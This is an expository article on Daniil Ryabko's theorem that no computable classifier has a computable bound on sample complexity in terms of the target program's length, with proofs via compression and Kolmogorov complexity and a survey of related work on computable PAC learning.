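# Daniil Ryabko on the computability and sample complexity of pattern recognition

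## The question and its definitions

Pattern recognition, or classification, is the task of predicting the label of a new object from a sample of labeled objects. For example, the object may be an image of a handwritten letter and the label the letter itself, or the object may be a list of symptoms and the label an illness. The number of examples a learner needs depends on what it can assume about the rule that assigns the labels. In *On Computability of Pattern Recognition Problems*, Daniil Ryabko (2005) studied the very weak assumption that some computer program computes the rule, with the learner knowing nothing else about it.

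The number of examples needed depends on whether the learner must be an algorithm. Without that requirement, some learner needs a number of examples that is linear in the length of the unknown program. For any learner that is an algorithm, the number grows faster than every computable function of that length, so no program can calculate from the length how many examples will be enough. Ryabko counts only examples and puts no limit on time or memory.

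The result exists in several versions. Ryabko posted a preprint in February 2005 from Royal Holloway, University of London; the copy in circulation, Ryabko (2013), *On sample complexity for computational pattern recognition*, is dated October 2013. The conference paper appeared later in 2005 in the proceedings of Algorithmic Learning Theory, when Ryabko worked at IDSIA, a Swiss AI research institute. A journal version, Ryabko (2007), *Sample Complexity for Computational Classification Problems*, followed in *Algorithmica*. Ryabko (2011), *Apprenabilité dans les problèmes de l'inférence séquentielle*, is a thesis for the habilitation, the French qualification for supervising research, and one section is based on the journal article. The definitions in the thesis are essentially the same as those in the preprint, but the thesis adds a reason for one of them, simplifies the bound for the idealised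 learner, and strengthens the main theorem from one hard target to infinitely many.

### Error, confidence and the VC dimension

In the standard model, an unknown probability distribution P generates objects independently. An unknown function η (eta) gives each object x a label η(x), here 0 or 1. The learner receives n labelled objects and predicts a label for every possible object. Its error is the probability that it mislabels a new object drawn from P.

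A sample can be unrepresentative by chance, so no learner can guarantee a small error every time. The aim is an error of at most ε (epsilon) with probability at least 1 − δ (delta) over the draw of the sample. With ε = δ = 0.05, at least 95% of samples should lead to guesses that are right at least 95% of the time. Computer scientists call this "probably approximately correct" learning, or PAC learning.

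With no assumption about η, convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Ryabko recalls that for any method and any sequence of numbers that shrinks to zero, some distribution and labelling keep the method's error above that sequence from some point on. Statistical learning theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis founded, therefore assumes that η belongs to some class C of functions. The VC dimension of C measures its richness as the size of the largest set of objects that functions in C can label in every possible way.

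For example, each interval on the real line gives label 1 to the points inside it and 0 to the points outside. Intervals can produce all four labellings of any two points, because some interval contains both, some interval contains neither, and for each point some interval contains it alone. They cannot produce all eight labellings of three points, because no interval contains the outer two and misses the middle one. The class of intervals therefore has VC dimension 2.

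In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, proved that a class is learnable, with a sample size that holds for every distribution and every target in the class, exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. Any learner that always picks a function from the class in agreement with the whole sample then needs at most

max( (4/ε)·log(2/δ), (8d/ε)·log(13/ε) )

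examples, with logarithms to base 2. The bound is linear in d. The learner in this theorem can be any function from samples to guesses, whether or not an algorithm can carry it out. Blumer and colleagues bring in computation only afterwards, and then as a demand for speed: the learner must run in polynomial time. Ryabko's question lies between these two settings, with a learner that must be an algorithm but may run for any finite time.

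The class of all computable functions has infinite VC dimension, because a program can contain a table that assigns any labels to any finite list of objects. If programs are limited to at most k bits, the class of functions they compute has VC dimension at most k. There are 2^(k+1) − 1 binary strings of at most k bits, so there are at most that many programs. Labelling d objects in every possible way takes 2^d different functions, so d cannot exceed k.

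### Targets, predictors and sample complexity

A function is computable if some Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can calculate its values. Some programs run forever on some inputs, so they define a function only on the rest. Ryabko's target, a *labelling function*, is a program η that, for some number t, halts on every binary string of length t and on no other input, and gives each of these strings the label 0 or 1. Xₜ is the set of these 2^t strings. It makes no difference if the program instead halts on every input and prints 00 on strings of the wrong length.

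The definition of *program length* uses a fixed list of all programs, with each program's position written in binary. The length l(η) is the number of bits in the first position that holds a program for η, which amounts to the length of the shortest such program.

Assuming that a program computes the target excludes no function at any single t, since Xₜ is finite and a program can list the label of every object in it. The restriction comes from the program's length. For t = 30, such a list takes more than a billion bits, whereas a loop of a few lines can compute whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A bound in terms of the program length l(η) means that simple targets should need few examples, however many objects there are.

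A *predictor* φ (phi) is a rule that takes n labelled strings of the same length t, plus a new string x of that length, and returns 0 or 1 as the guess for x's label. A *computable predictor* is one that a single algorithm can carry out for all n and t. If each pair of n and t could have its own algorithm, every predictor would count as computable, because each pair has finitely many possible inputs and a table could hold all the answers. The preprint does not state this requirement explicitly, but the thesis makes it clearer by encoding the sample and the new string as a single input to one function.

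The *sample complexity* takes two steps to define. Let δₙ(φ, η, ε) be the largest probability, over all distributions on Xₜ, that a random sample of n objects leaves φ with an error above ε. Then

N(φ, η, δ, ε) = the least n for which δₙ(φ, η, ε) ≤ δ.

This number, N, is defined for one predictor and one target, under the worst-case distribution of objects. Since the target is unknown, nobody can know N before learning starts. Soloveichik (2008), in *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers*, points out that such a quantity is still useful for comparing how many examples two learners would need for a given target. The definition also concerns only the first sample size that suffices, so a badly built predictor can still get worse again with more data.

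Ryabko restricts each target to strings of one length because the strings stand in for real numbers, as binary expansions cut off after t digits, and a program defined on strings of every length need not correspond to any function of real numbers. Parity, the sum of a string's bits modulo 2, is an example. Appending a 1 to an expansion flips its label, so the labels do not converge as the approximation gets finer.

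In the thesis, Ryabko derives the same restriction by requiring a target to accept every infinite binary string as input and always halt. The finite beginnings of strings that the program can read to the end without having halted form a tree in which each node has at most two branches. If the tree were infinite, it would contain an infinite path by König's lemma, and the program would never halt on that path. The tree is therefore finite, so there is a position t beyond which the program never reads, whatever the input. This means that a computable function of infinite strings depends only on their first t digits.

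The narrow definition also makes a negative result stronger, because an impossibility proof then holds even for a small, well-behaved family of targets and does not rely on strange ones.

Ryabko requires the predictor to be computable but sets no limit on its memory or on how long it takes over each guess, as long as it finishes. Anything it cannot do is therefore a consequence of being an algorithm. Most work on learning by algorithms follows Leslie Valiant in requiring polynomial running time, usually for narrow classes such as finite automata. In that setting, a failure to learn may mean only that the computation takes too long, even though the sample contains enough information.

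### The shortest-program rule

Without the demand for computability, a very simple predictor does well. Given a sample, find the shortest program that gives every object in it the right label, and use that program to label everything else. Ryabko states the guarantee as Proposition 1. For this predictor φ, every labelling function η and all positive ε and δ,

N(φ, η, δ, ε) ≤ max( l(η)·(8/ε)·log(13/ε), (4/ε)·log(2/δ) ).

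The proof relies on the target itself fitting the sample, which means that the shortest program that fits is no longer than l(η). The predictor thus always chooses from the functions of length at most l(η), a class whose VC dimension is at most l(η), and its choice agrees with the whole sample. The bound of Blumer and colleagues then applies with l(η) in place of d. The predictor does not use l(η), so the guarantee holds even though the learner does not know the target program's length.

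Because the class is finite, plain counting gives a smaller number. Write l for l(η).

1. Take any one program whose error exceeds ε. A random object reveals a mistake with probability greater than ε, so the program agrees with all n examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).
2. There are fewer than 2^(l+1) programs of length at most l. The probability that at least one bad program among them agrees with all n examples is at most the sum of the separate probabilities (the "union bound"), and so less than 2^(l+1)·e^(−εn).
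3. This is at most δ as soon as n ≥ [(l + 1)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)]/ε, where ln is the natural logarithm.

If no bad program survives the sample, then the shortest surviving program has error at most ε, and the predictor has succeeded.

Suppose that the target has a program of 1,000 bits and that ε = δ = 0.05. Counting gives a bound of (1,001 × 0.693 + 3.0)/0.05, or about 14,000 examples. In the formula of Proposition 1, the first term is 1,000 × 160 × 8.02, or about 1.28 million, and the second is only about 426, so the bound is about 1.28 million. This is about ninety times larger because the formula, which comes from Blumer and colleagues, also covers infinite classes such as the intervals, where counting functions gives no bound. Both bounds are linear in program length, so they roughly double for a target of 2,000 bits.

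In the thesis, Ryabko shortens the proposition to (const/ε)·l(η)·log(1/δ), without the factor log(13/ε). The counting argument supports this form, and a constant of about 2.1 is enough when δ is at most one half and the program is at least one bit long.

### Why no algorithm can follow the rule

The obvious way to find the shortest fitting program is to run every program on the sample, in order of length, and stop at the first that gets every label right. This search can get stuck because some programs never halt.

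Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input. If some algorithm H could, then one could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to determine whether p halts when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if p halts, and halts if p runs forever. When given its own text, D would halt exactly if it did not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

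Suppose that, in applying the shortest-program rule, we have run a 200-bit program for a billion steps on the first object of the sample without getting a label. The program may halt on the next step, label the whole sample correctly and be the one the rule requires. Or it may run forever, in which case the search should skip it. No general procedure can distinguish these cases. The same problem arises outside the sample, because the chosen program must also halt on every other string in Xₜ.

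An algorithm can avoid getting stuck by running all programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time. It will eventually find one that fits the examples, since the target does, but that program need not be the shortest. Soloveichik points out that a correct program early in the list may be very slow. If the search moves on to later candidates before that program finishes, it needs more examples to test them, because with more candidates there is a greater chance that a wrong one fits by luck.

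A halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers every question about whether a program halts, removes the difficulty. With its help Soloveichik's learner tests the programs strictly in order, decides for itself when it has enough data, and uses at most

[2·ln i + ln(1/δ) + ln(π²/6)]/ε

examples, rounded up, where i is the position of the target in the list. A program of 1,000 bits has a position below 2^1001, which gives about 28,000 examples for ε = δ = 0.05. That is twice the figure from counting, since the learner has to spread its allowance for bad luck over an infinite list of candidates. A known limit on the running time of the target would help as well: the search could abandon every candidate that exceeded the limit, and the shortest-program rule would become an algorithm, though perhaps a hopelessly slow one.

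This search fails, and Ryabko's main theorem shows that no other algorithm can achieve a linear bound either, or even an exponential one.

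## Why no computable learner has a computable bound

Take any computable predictor φ and any computable function β (beta) from whole numbers to whole numbers. We can think of β as a proposed bound, meaning that β(l(η)) examples should be enough for φ to learn any target η. Theorem 1 of Ryabko refutes every such proposal. There are always a labelling function η and a sample size n > β(l(η)) such that

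P{ x ∈ Xₜ : φ(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ, x) ≠ η(x) } > 0.05

for all x₁, …, xₙ in Xₜ, where yᵢ = η(xᵢ) and P is the uniform distribution on Xₜ. After n correctly labelled examples, the predictor still mislabels more than 5% of the strings of length t. The function β can be 2^k, 2^(2^k) or anything else that an algorithm can compute.

Corollary 1 puts this in terms of sample complexity. For every computable predictor φ, every computable β and every δ < 1,

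sup { N(φ, η, δ, 0.05) : l(η) ≤ k } > β(k)

for all k from some point on. In other words, the hardest target with a program of at most k bits needs more than β(k) examples. The shortest-program rule, which no algorithm can follow, needs only a number linear in k.

The confidence level makes no difference, because the error exceeds 5% for every sample, not only unlucky ones. Choosing the examples does not help either, because in Theorem 1 the predictor fails on every list of n objects, including any list it might have selected and even one chosen by a teacher who knows the target. In other problems, active learning, where the learner selects which objects are labelled, can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, gives the example of binary search, which reaches error ε with on the order of log(1/ε) labels, whereas a learner that receives random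 examples needs on the order of 1/ε.

### Simple strings that a compressor misses

Ryabko proves the theorem using data compression. A *data compressor* ψ is a computable function from binary strings to binary strings that gives different outputs for different inputs, so the output determines the original. It compresses a string x if ψ(x) is shorter than x. There are 2^L strings of length L but only 2^L − 1 shorter ones, so every compressor fails to compress at least one string of each length.

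We need Kolmogorov complexity to state precisely whether a good compressor fails only on strings without any pattern. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) defines it through decompression. The complexity of x under a decompression algorithm U is the length of the shortest string y for which U(y) = x. Some algorithms are optimal, meaning that no other algorithm gives complexities that are smaller by more than a constant. We fix an optimal U and write C(x) for the complexity of x under it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while more than 99% of strings of length L have complexity within a constant of L. If f is a computable function, then C(f(x)) ≤ C(x) + c, where c depends only on f, because a description of x becomes a description of f(x) when we add a program for f.

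The output of a compressor is itself a description of the original string, so its length is an upper bound on C(x), up to a constant. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2008), in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I*, show that compressors correspond to the computable upper bounds on complexity. Ryabko's Lemma 1 shows that each of these bounds is extremely loose somewhere. Let γ (gamma) be any computable function that increases to infinity, however slowly. Then for every data compressor ψ there is a string x with

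C(x) ≤ γ(|x|) and |ψ(x)| ≥ |x|,

where |x| is the length of x. The first million binary digits of π are an everyday example of the same effect. A short program prints them, but an ordinary file compressor finds no pattern to use.

The proof of the lemma lists all binary strings by length, and alphabetically within each length. Let x_r be the r-th string on this list that ψ fails to compress. An algorithm can find x_r from r by running ψ on the strings in order, so C(x_r) ≤ C(r) + c, where c depends only on ψ. Also, x_r comes at position r of the full list or later, so its length is at least |r|, the length of the string at position r.

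It remains to find a number r whose complexity is very low for its size, namely C(r) ≤ γ(|r|) − c. If there were no such r, then γ(|r|) − c would be a computable lower bound on complexity that grows without limit. Shen proves that no such bound exists, using a formal version of the Berry paradox about "the smallest number that nobody can define in twelve words". Given a number q, an algorithm could use the bound to search for some r with complexity above q. But then q would serve as a description of r, and writing q takes only about log q bits. For large q this is a contradiction, since log q plus a constant is less than q. So a suitable r exists, and

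C(x_r) ≤ C(r) + c ≤ γ(|r|) ≤ γ(|x_r|),

although ψ does not compress x_r.

The argument gives arbitrarily long strings of this kind. It still works if we count only the failures whose length is a power of 2, because ψ fails at every length. The next step uses both facts.

### From learning to compression

A target on Xₜ is a table of m = 2^t labels, or equivalently a string y of m bits. If a predictor can learn the target from a few examples, we can store those examples and a list of the predictor's mistakes instead of the table. We can then recover the remaining labels by running the predictor on the stored examples and correcting the listed mistakes.

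Suppose that Theorem 1 is false for some φ and β. Then for every target η and every n > β(l(η)), there is at least one sample of n objects after which φ mislabels at most 5% of Xₜ. Ryabko uses this to build a compressor. Given a string y of length m = 2^t, let η_y be the labelling with table y, and let n be √m, rounded down if necessary. The compressor runs φ on every possible sample of n objects and counts the mistakes. If more than 0.05m mistakes remain every time, it outputs a 0 followed by y. It does the same with strings whose length is not a power of 2. Otherwise it picks a sample that leaves at most 0.05m mistakes, and outputs a 1 followed by three items:

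1. The number m, in a code that marks its own end. This takes at most 2·log m bits.
2. The order of the objects in the sample. This takes at most 4n·log n bits, which is 2√m·log m.
3. A string K with one symbol for each object in Xₜ. The symbol is a star if the object lies outside the sample and φ labels it correctly. Otherwise the symbol gives the object's true label and shows whether the object belongs to the sample or is a mistake outside it.

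Most symbols in K are stars, so Ryabko writes each pair of adjacent stars as a single 0 and every other symbol as four bits starting with 1. A string of stars alone would take m/2 bits. Each other symbol adds at most 7 bits to this: it takes four bits itself and may leave a neighbouring star without a partner, which then also takes four, while in pairs the two would have taken half a bit each. (A star left over at the very end needs no code, since m is known.) There are at most 0.05m + n symbols other than stars, so K takes at most m/2 + 7(0.05m + n) bits. The whole output has at most

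0.85m + 7√m + 2√m·log m + 2·log m + 1

bits. For strings of length t = 20 the table has m = 1,048,576 bits, and the formula gives about 939,000. Nearly all of this is the first term, about 891,000 bits. The order of the 1,024 examples takes another 41,000.

Decompression reverses these steps. K and the stored order give the labelled sample, φ turns the sample into a guess for every object, and K corrects the wrong guesses.

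This compressor shortens every sufficiently long table y for which √m > β(l(η_y)). A description of y plus some fixed number b of further bits gives a program for η_y, so l(η_y) ≤ C(y) + b. We may assume β is increasing, because replacing it with a larger function only weakens the supposed bound. Let γ(m) be the largest k for which β(k + b) < √m. The compressor then shortens every sufficiently long table whose complexity is at most γ(m). But γ is computable and increases to infinity, so by Lemma 1 the compressor fails to shorten some such table. This contradiction proves Theorem 1.

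The figure of 0.05 comes from the code for K and has no other significance. With error ε in place of 0.05, the coefficient of m is 1/2 + 7ε. Compression requires this coefficient to be below 1, so any ε below 1/14 (about 0.071) would work.

Two details of the published calculation need correcting, although neither affects the theorem. With the constants shown, the output is shorter than the table only from about m = 2^17, not for all m > 2^10 as Ryabko states. At m = 2^10, the formula gives 1,755 bits for a table of 1,024. The higher threshold is enough because the proof needs only long tables. The first arXiv version also used larger samples, with n = m/log m. The count then fails because the allowance for the order of the sample approaches 4m bits, but taking n = √m fixes this.

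### A target that simulates the learner

There is also a shorter, direct proof, though it is a reconstruction, not Ryabko's own argument. A short program can simulate the predictor, search for a labelling that the predictor cannot learn from a small sample, and then compute that labelling itself. Soloveichik uses the same kind of simulation for a related result.

We first check that such a labelling exists. Take t = 10, so that there are 1,024 objects and 2^1024 labellings, and consider samples of 32 objects. There are 1,024^32 = 2^320 ways to choose the objects in order, and 2^32 ways to label them. From each labelled sample, φ produces one labelling of all 1,024 objects. This labelling has error at most 5% only if it differs from the target on at most 51 objects.

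To count the labellings this close to a guess we can use a bound on sums of binomial coefficients from *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* (2014). For ε ≤ 1/2, the number of ways to choose at most εm objects out of m is at most 2^(H(ε)·m), where

H(ε) = −ε·log ε − (1 − ε)·log(1 − ε)

is the binary entropy function. Since H(0.05) is about 0.286, fewer than 2^294 labellings lie within 5% of any one guess. Altogether, φ can reach 5% error on at most about 2^(320 + 32 + 294) = 2^646 labellings, even if it sees the most helpful sample for each. Including samples of fewer than 32 objects barely changes this number. All the other labellings, which are nearly all of the 2^1024, defeat φ at every sample size up to 32.

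The count also shows why the predictor fails even with a knowledgeable teacher. A teacher could encode information about the rest of the table in the choice and order of the objects. But 32 examples can carry at most 320 bits this way, plus 32 bits from the labels.

For general t, the number of labellings that φ can learn to error ε from √m examples is at most about

2^( √m·(log m + 1) + H(ε)·m ).

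For every ε below 1/2, H(ε) is less than 1, so this is a fraction of the 2^m labellings that approaches zero as m grows. The theorem therefore holds with any such ε in place of 0.05, although a larger ε requires longer strings. For ε = 0.49, the counting argument first works at t = 34. The theorem does not extend to ε = 1/2, because a predictor that gives every object the label of its first example makes at most 50% errors when that example has the more common label, and there is always a sample for which it does.

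The hard target can now be written as a program. Given a string of length t, the program goes through all labellings of Xₜ in a fixed order. For each labelling, it runs φ on every sample of every size up to √m. It stops at the first labelling for which φ's error is above ε on every sample, and outputs the label which that labelling gives to the string. The search always ends, because φ halts on every input and a suitable labelling exists once t is large enough. The program would be extremely slow, but Ryabko puts no limit on the running time of targets.

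The program consists of the text of φ, a fixed search routine and the number t, so its length is a constant plus roughly log t bits. Its sample complexity exceeds √m = 2^(t/2), which grows doubly exponentially with the program's length. To exceed an arbitrary computable β, the program can contain a number k instead of t and calculate t as the first sufficiently large number for which 2^(t/2) > β(k). Writing k takes about log k bits, so for all large k the whole program is shorter than k bits, and φ needs more than β(k) examples to learn it.

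This proves both the theorem and the corollary. Theorem 1 concerns a single sample size n above β(l(η)), but Corollary 1 requires the predictor to fail at every size up to β(k), because N is the first sample size that suffices. Ryabko does not prove this step separately. Here it follows because the program searches for a labelling that defeats φ at all the smaller sizes too.

The proof uses the computability of φ only when the program simulates φ. By the same counting argument, there are also labellings that the shortest-program rule cannot learn from √m examples. But no short program can find them, because no program can carry out the rule.

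### One program length or all of them

For any one fixed program length k, say 1,000 bits, there is a computable predictor that needs only linearly many examples, so the theorem is not about any particular length. Only finitely many targets have programs of k bits or fewer, and each is a finite table of labels. An algorithm can have all these tables built in. It picks the first table of the right string length that fits the sample and uses it to label everything else. It always halts because it never runs an unknown program. The counting argument for the shortest-program rule then gives the linear bound.

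This gives a different algorithm for each k. Theorem 1 rules out a single algorithm that works for all k with a computable bound on the number of examples. No general procedure can construct the separate algorithms from k. To fill in the tables, it would have to determine which programs of at most k bits are labelling functions, and that would require solving the halting problem.

The result also holds if the learner is told k. Suppose an algorithm A receives k along with the sample and is supposed to learn every target of at most k bits from at most β(k) examples. The hard target can contain k and supply it to A when simulating A. For large k the target is still shorter than k bits, so A should be able to learn it, but by construction A cannot.

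The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the size of the separate algorithms. The target that defeats a predictor is about as long as the predictor's own program, plus a multiple of log k and a constant that depends on β. A predictor that handles every target of up to k bits within β(k) examples must therefore have a program nearly k bits long, or longer.

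## What a computable learner can still guarantee

Ryabko's theorem rules out a computable bound on the number of examples in terms of program length. However, a very crude learner has a bound that no algorithm can compute.

### A finite bound that no algorithm can compute

The memorising predictor repeats the label of any string that appeared in the sample and answers 0 for every other string. In Proposition 2, Ryabko states that for all k, ε and δ, some finite number of examples is enough for this predictor to learn every target with a program of at most k bits.

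There are only finitely many such programs, and each labelling function among them accepts strings of a single length. Let T(k) be the greatest of these lengths. On strings of length t there are 2^(2^t) possible labellings, and the predictor always picks one that agrees with the sample. The counting argument for the shortest-program rule then shows that

[2^t·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)]/ε

examples are enough. For ε = δ = 0.05 this is about 14,300 examples when t = 10 and about 15 billion when t = 30. With T(k) in place of t, the formula covers every target of up to k bits.

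T(k) grows like the busy beaver function B(k), the largest number that a program of at most k bits can print before halting. If a program prints t, a fixed amount of extra code turns it into a labelling function that accepts exactly the strings of length t. Conversely, an algorithm can find t from a labelling function by running it on all strings in parallel until it halts on one. T and B are therefore the same up to a constant shift in k. B outgrows every computable function f because a program of only about log k bits can contain k and print f(k) + 1.

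The memorising predictor does need this many examples. If the target gives every string the label 1, the predictor is wrong on every string it has not seen. Under the uniform distribution, it must therefore see at least 95% of the strings to reach 5% error.

Other computable predictors do better on such simple targets, but the worst case is similar for all of them. The hard target that simulates the predictor can contain a program that prints t instead of t itself. If this is the program of at most k bits that prints the largest number, then t = B(k). The predictor then needs more than 2^(B(k)/2) examples for a target whose program is only c bits longer than k, where c is a constant that depends on the predictor.

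The bound is uncomputable as a function of program length, but as a function of t it is the simple formula above, and the learner can find t from its first example. This is of little use in practice, because for strings of 100 bits the formula gives a bound of more than 10^31 examples, however simple the target is.

Ryabko considers the objection that Proposition 2 holds only because each target has a finite domain, which a learner can eventually memorise. To answer it, he replaces the targets with programs that read an infinite binary string from a tape and must halt with the label 0 or 1 on every string. There are uncountably many of these strings, so no learner can memorise them all.

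As the argument with König's lemma showed, each of these programs has a position r beyond which it never reads, whatever the input (Lemma 2 in the 2005 paper). The predictor in Proposition 3 can therefore use a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new string the label of the example that shares the longest prefix with it. With n examples, the predictor compares only the first n digits, so that it does not run forever when two strings are equal. If the target reads only the first r bits, any example that agrees with the new string on those bits has the correct label. There are 2^r possible prefixes of this length, so the bound for the memorising predictor holds with r in place of t. Each k therefore still has a finite bound, even though the domain is now infinite.

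The argument does require the target to halt on every infinite string. A program that computes the parity of finite strings of every length has no such position r, because it must always read the whole string.

### A learner that decides when to stop

Soloveichik allows targets of this more general kind. The objects are all finite binary strings, and the target can be any computable function that labels each one. The learner receives ε and δ, requests examples one at a time, and decides when to stop. It must halt for every target and every distribution, and the program it outputs must have error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

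Theorem 2 of Soloveichik shows that an algorithm can do this. It tests all programs in parallel, adding one program in each round and advancing every test by one step. To pass, program i has to label the first m(i) examples correctly. Here m(i) is the bound given earlier for the learner with a halting oracle, and it grows with the logarithm of i.

The learner eliminates any program that gets a label wrong and outputs the first program that passes its test. For ε = δ = 0.05, the first program on the list must label 70 examples correctly, the 1,000th must label 347 correctly, and the 1,000,000th must label 623 correctly.

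If the i-th program on the list has error above ε, it passes its test with probability less than (6/π²)·δ/i², and these bounds add up to δ over the list. The search always ends, since the target is on the list and passes its test. The output may be a program that runs forever on some strings, which count as errors. Soloveichik allows such outputs because no algorithm can list exactly the programs that always halt.

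Unlike the learner with a halting oracle (Theorem 4), this one has no fixed limit on the number of examples it requests, and Theorem 5 shows that no computable learner has a limit that holds for every distribution. For every computable learner, there is a single target for which, given any number m, some distribution makes the learner request more than m examples with high probability. With ε = δ = 0.05, this probability can be as close as we like to 80.5%.

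This follows from the case where d strings are equally likely and each is labelled by a coin flip. If the learner stops after at most m examples, it mislabels on average half of the strings it has not seen, so it cannot stop this early very often and still be accurate. If d is one billion, some labelling makes the learner request more than one million examples with probability at least 80%.

So far the labelling depends on m. Soloveichik combines the hard labellings for all values of m into one program. The program reads its input string as a code for δ, ε, m, d and a position i between 1 and d. It simulates the learner on every labelling of the d strings that share the first four values, finds the labelling that most often makes the learner request more than m examples, and outputs that labelling's label for string i. Each m has its own group of strings, and the distribution determines which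 group the learner's examples come from.

Soloveichik cites Ryabko's 2005 paper and notes that in it the sample size comes from outside the learner. The difference in domain matters more for the bound. Ryabko's targets each cover strings of one length, so the memorising predictor has a finite sample complexity for each target, and the uncomputable growth appears only as programs get longer. On the infinite domain, the sample complexity has no bound even for a single target. The same construction also works against a predictor that is given m examples, because the target can contain, for each m, a labelling of d strings on which that predictor does badly.

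A different benefit of the stopping rule is that Soloveichik's learner stops only after a test that makes its output reliable, although nobody can predict when that will be. In contrast, a predictor given n examples returns a guess even if n is too small.

### Learning from a restricted class

Learners usually choose from a restricted class of functions, such as intervals, instead of considering every program. In *On Learnability with Computable Learners*, Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2020) introduced computable PAC learning, in which the class is fixed in advance and the learner must be an algorithm that turns a sample into a program for a computable function. They showed that a finite VC dimension no longer guarantees that a class is learnable in this setting.

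A computable learner can guarantee the bound of Blumer and colleagues if an algorithm can list programs for all functions in the class and one of these functions provides the labels. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2025) describe such a learner in *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning*. It goes through the list until it finds a function that fits the whole sample, and the search always succeeds because the function that provides the labels is on the list.

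The same method helps a learner that knows an upper limit k on the length of the target's program. The learner can run all programs of at most k bits in parallel on every string in Xₜ and choose the first program that halts on every string and fits the sample. The counting argument then gives the same linear bound as for the shortest-program rule, with k in place of the target's program length.

This is consistent with the earlier result that knowing k does not help, because that result is about learners that halt on every sample. The hard target has to simulate the learner on all possible labellings, but this learner runs forever if no program of at most k bits fits the sample. If k is too small, the learner may therefore never answer, but any answer it gives still has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

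Listing the functions is not enough when the labels can be arbitrary, for example because some are wrong. In this *agnostic* setting, the learner must come within ε of the error of the best function in the class, but an algorithm that goes through the list cannot determine whether a better function comes later.

Sterkenburg (2022), in *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners*, gave a class of VC dimension 1 that no algorithm can learn in this setting. This answered a question from *Open Problem* by Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2021). The objects are the numbers of programs. For each s, the class contains the function that gives x the label 1 if program x halts on input x within s steps, and 0 otherwise. If the slower of two programs has the label 1, the faster one does too, so the class cannot label any two objects in all four ways.

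The proof assumes that such a learner exists and derives a contradiction. For some n, one could use the learner to compute, for any n objects, a labelling that no function in the class produces, by simulating the learner on all labellings and picking one on which it fails. By a standard theorem about self-reference, there are n programs that can all use one another's numbers. Each program can therefore compute this labelling for the n numbers and halt on its own number exactly if that number's label is 1. After enough steps, the programs that have halted are exactly those whose numbers are labelled 1, so some function in the class does produce the labelling, which is a contradiction.

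Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Find a witness or shatter*, turned this idea into an exact criterion. If a class has VC dimension k, then for any k + 1 objects there is a labelling that no function in the class produces. The *effective VC dimension* is the smallest k for which an algorithm can always find such a labelling. An algorithm can learn a class in the agnostic setting exactly when this number is finite. Sterkenburg's class has VC dimension 1 but infinite effective VC dimension. Kattermann and Krapp (2025), in *Recursively Enumerably Representable Classes and Computable Versions of the Fundamental Theorem*, showed that the effective VC dimension can equal the ordinary VC dimension or any larger value, including infinity.

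These examples rely on numberings of programs, and more ordinary classes may not have the problem. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor argue in *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024) that under mild conditions, such as the existence of a list, any "natural" class with finite VC dimension has a computable learner. Kattermann and Krapp point out that some classes without a list are exceptions, though they may count as natural.

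### Sample size within one class

Sterkenburg also asked when a learner has a computable bound on the number of examples it needs. A *proper* learner, whose output must belong to the class, can have such a bound exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and an algorithm can find a function in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on any given sample.

One direction follows from the usual bounds, which an algorithm can calculate from the VC dimension. The other direction uses a sample of n examples and a distribution that draws each with probability 1/n, so each extra mistake adds 1/n to the error. The computable bound gives a number m of draws that is enough for the learner to get closer than 1/n to the best possible error. An algorithm can run the learner on every sequence of m draws, and at least one run must produce a function that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample.

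It follows, as Delle Rose and colleagues observe, that if a proper learner has any computable bound, however large, then another computable learner for the same class has a polynomial bound. The second learner needs on the order of n²·log n examples to come within 1/n of the best error with probability at least 1 − 1/n. So no class has a best computable bound that is exponential, for example.

Some classes have a computable proper learner but no computable bound. Delle Rose and colleagues constructed such a class. An algorithm can even decide whether a function with finitely many 1s belongs to it, given a list of where the 1s are. They start with a set S of numbers that an algorithm can list but not decide, such as the numbers of halting programs. They divide the even numbers into blocks of sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on. The class contains every function that assigns 1 to all but one member of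 a single block. If k is in S, the class also contains a function that assigns 1 to the whole block of size k and to one odd number that records when k appears in the list of S.

Suppose that a sample contains every member of block k once, all with the label 1. The class has a perfect fit only if k is in S, which no algorithm can decide. A learner can settle for a function that misses one member, which gives an error of 1/k. With m examples, it also checks the first m entries in the list of S. The extra error can still be large if k is small and appears late in the list. Every number in S appears eventually, so the extra error goes to zero. But no computable function bounds how long this takes, since we could use such a bound to work out how long to wait for k before concluding that it is not in S.

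This example keeps the class fixed and increases the required accuracy, whereas Ryabko keeps the accuracy at 5% and increases the program length. The example also depends on requiring the learner to output functions in the class, since Delle Rose and colleagues show that without this requirement, every class with a computable learner has one with a computable bound. Ryabko's theorem does not depend on the requirement, because his predictors may already output any labelling.

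### Finding a learner from a description of the class

Each class in a family may have a computable learner even though no single algorithm can find that learner from a description of the class. The same was true of the separate predictors for each program length k. *Uniform Computability of PAC Learning* (Brattka and Chirache, 2026) studies which information about a class is enough to compute an agnostic learner and its sample bound.

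Brattka and Chirache consider closed classes. A class is closed if it contains every function that, for each n, agrees with some function in the class on the first n objects. Positive information is a list of the finite label patterns that occur at the start of some function in the class. Negative information is a list of enough non-occurring patterns to rule out every function outside the class, and full information combines both. The table shows their results for classes of finite VC dimension.

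| Information | Output must be in the class | Any output allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Full, with a bound on the VC dimension | computable | computable |
| Negative, with a bound | computable in the limit | computable |
| Positive, with a bound | computable in the limit | computable with guessing |
| Full, no bound | computable with finitely many revisions | computable with finitely many revisions |
| Positive, no bound | computable in the limit | computable in the limit |
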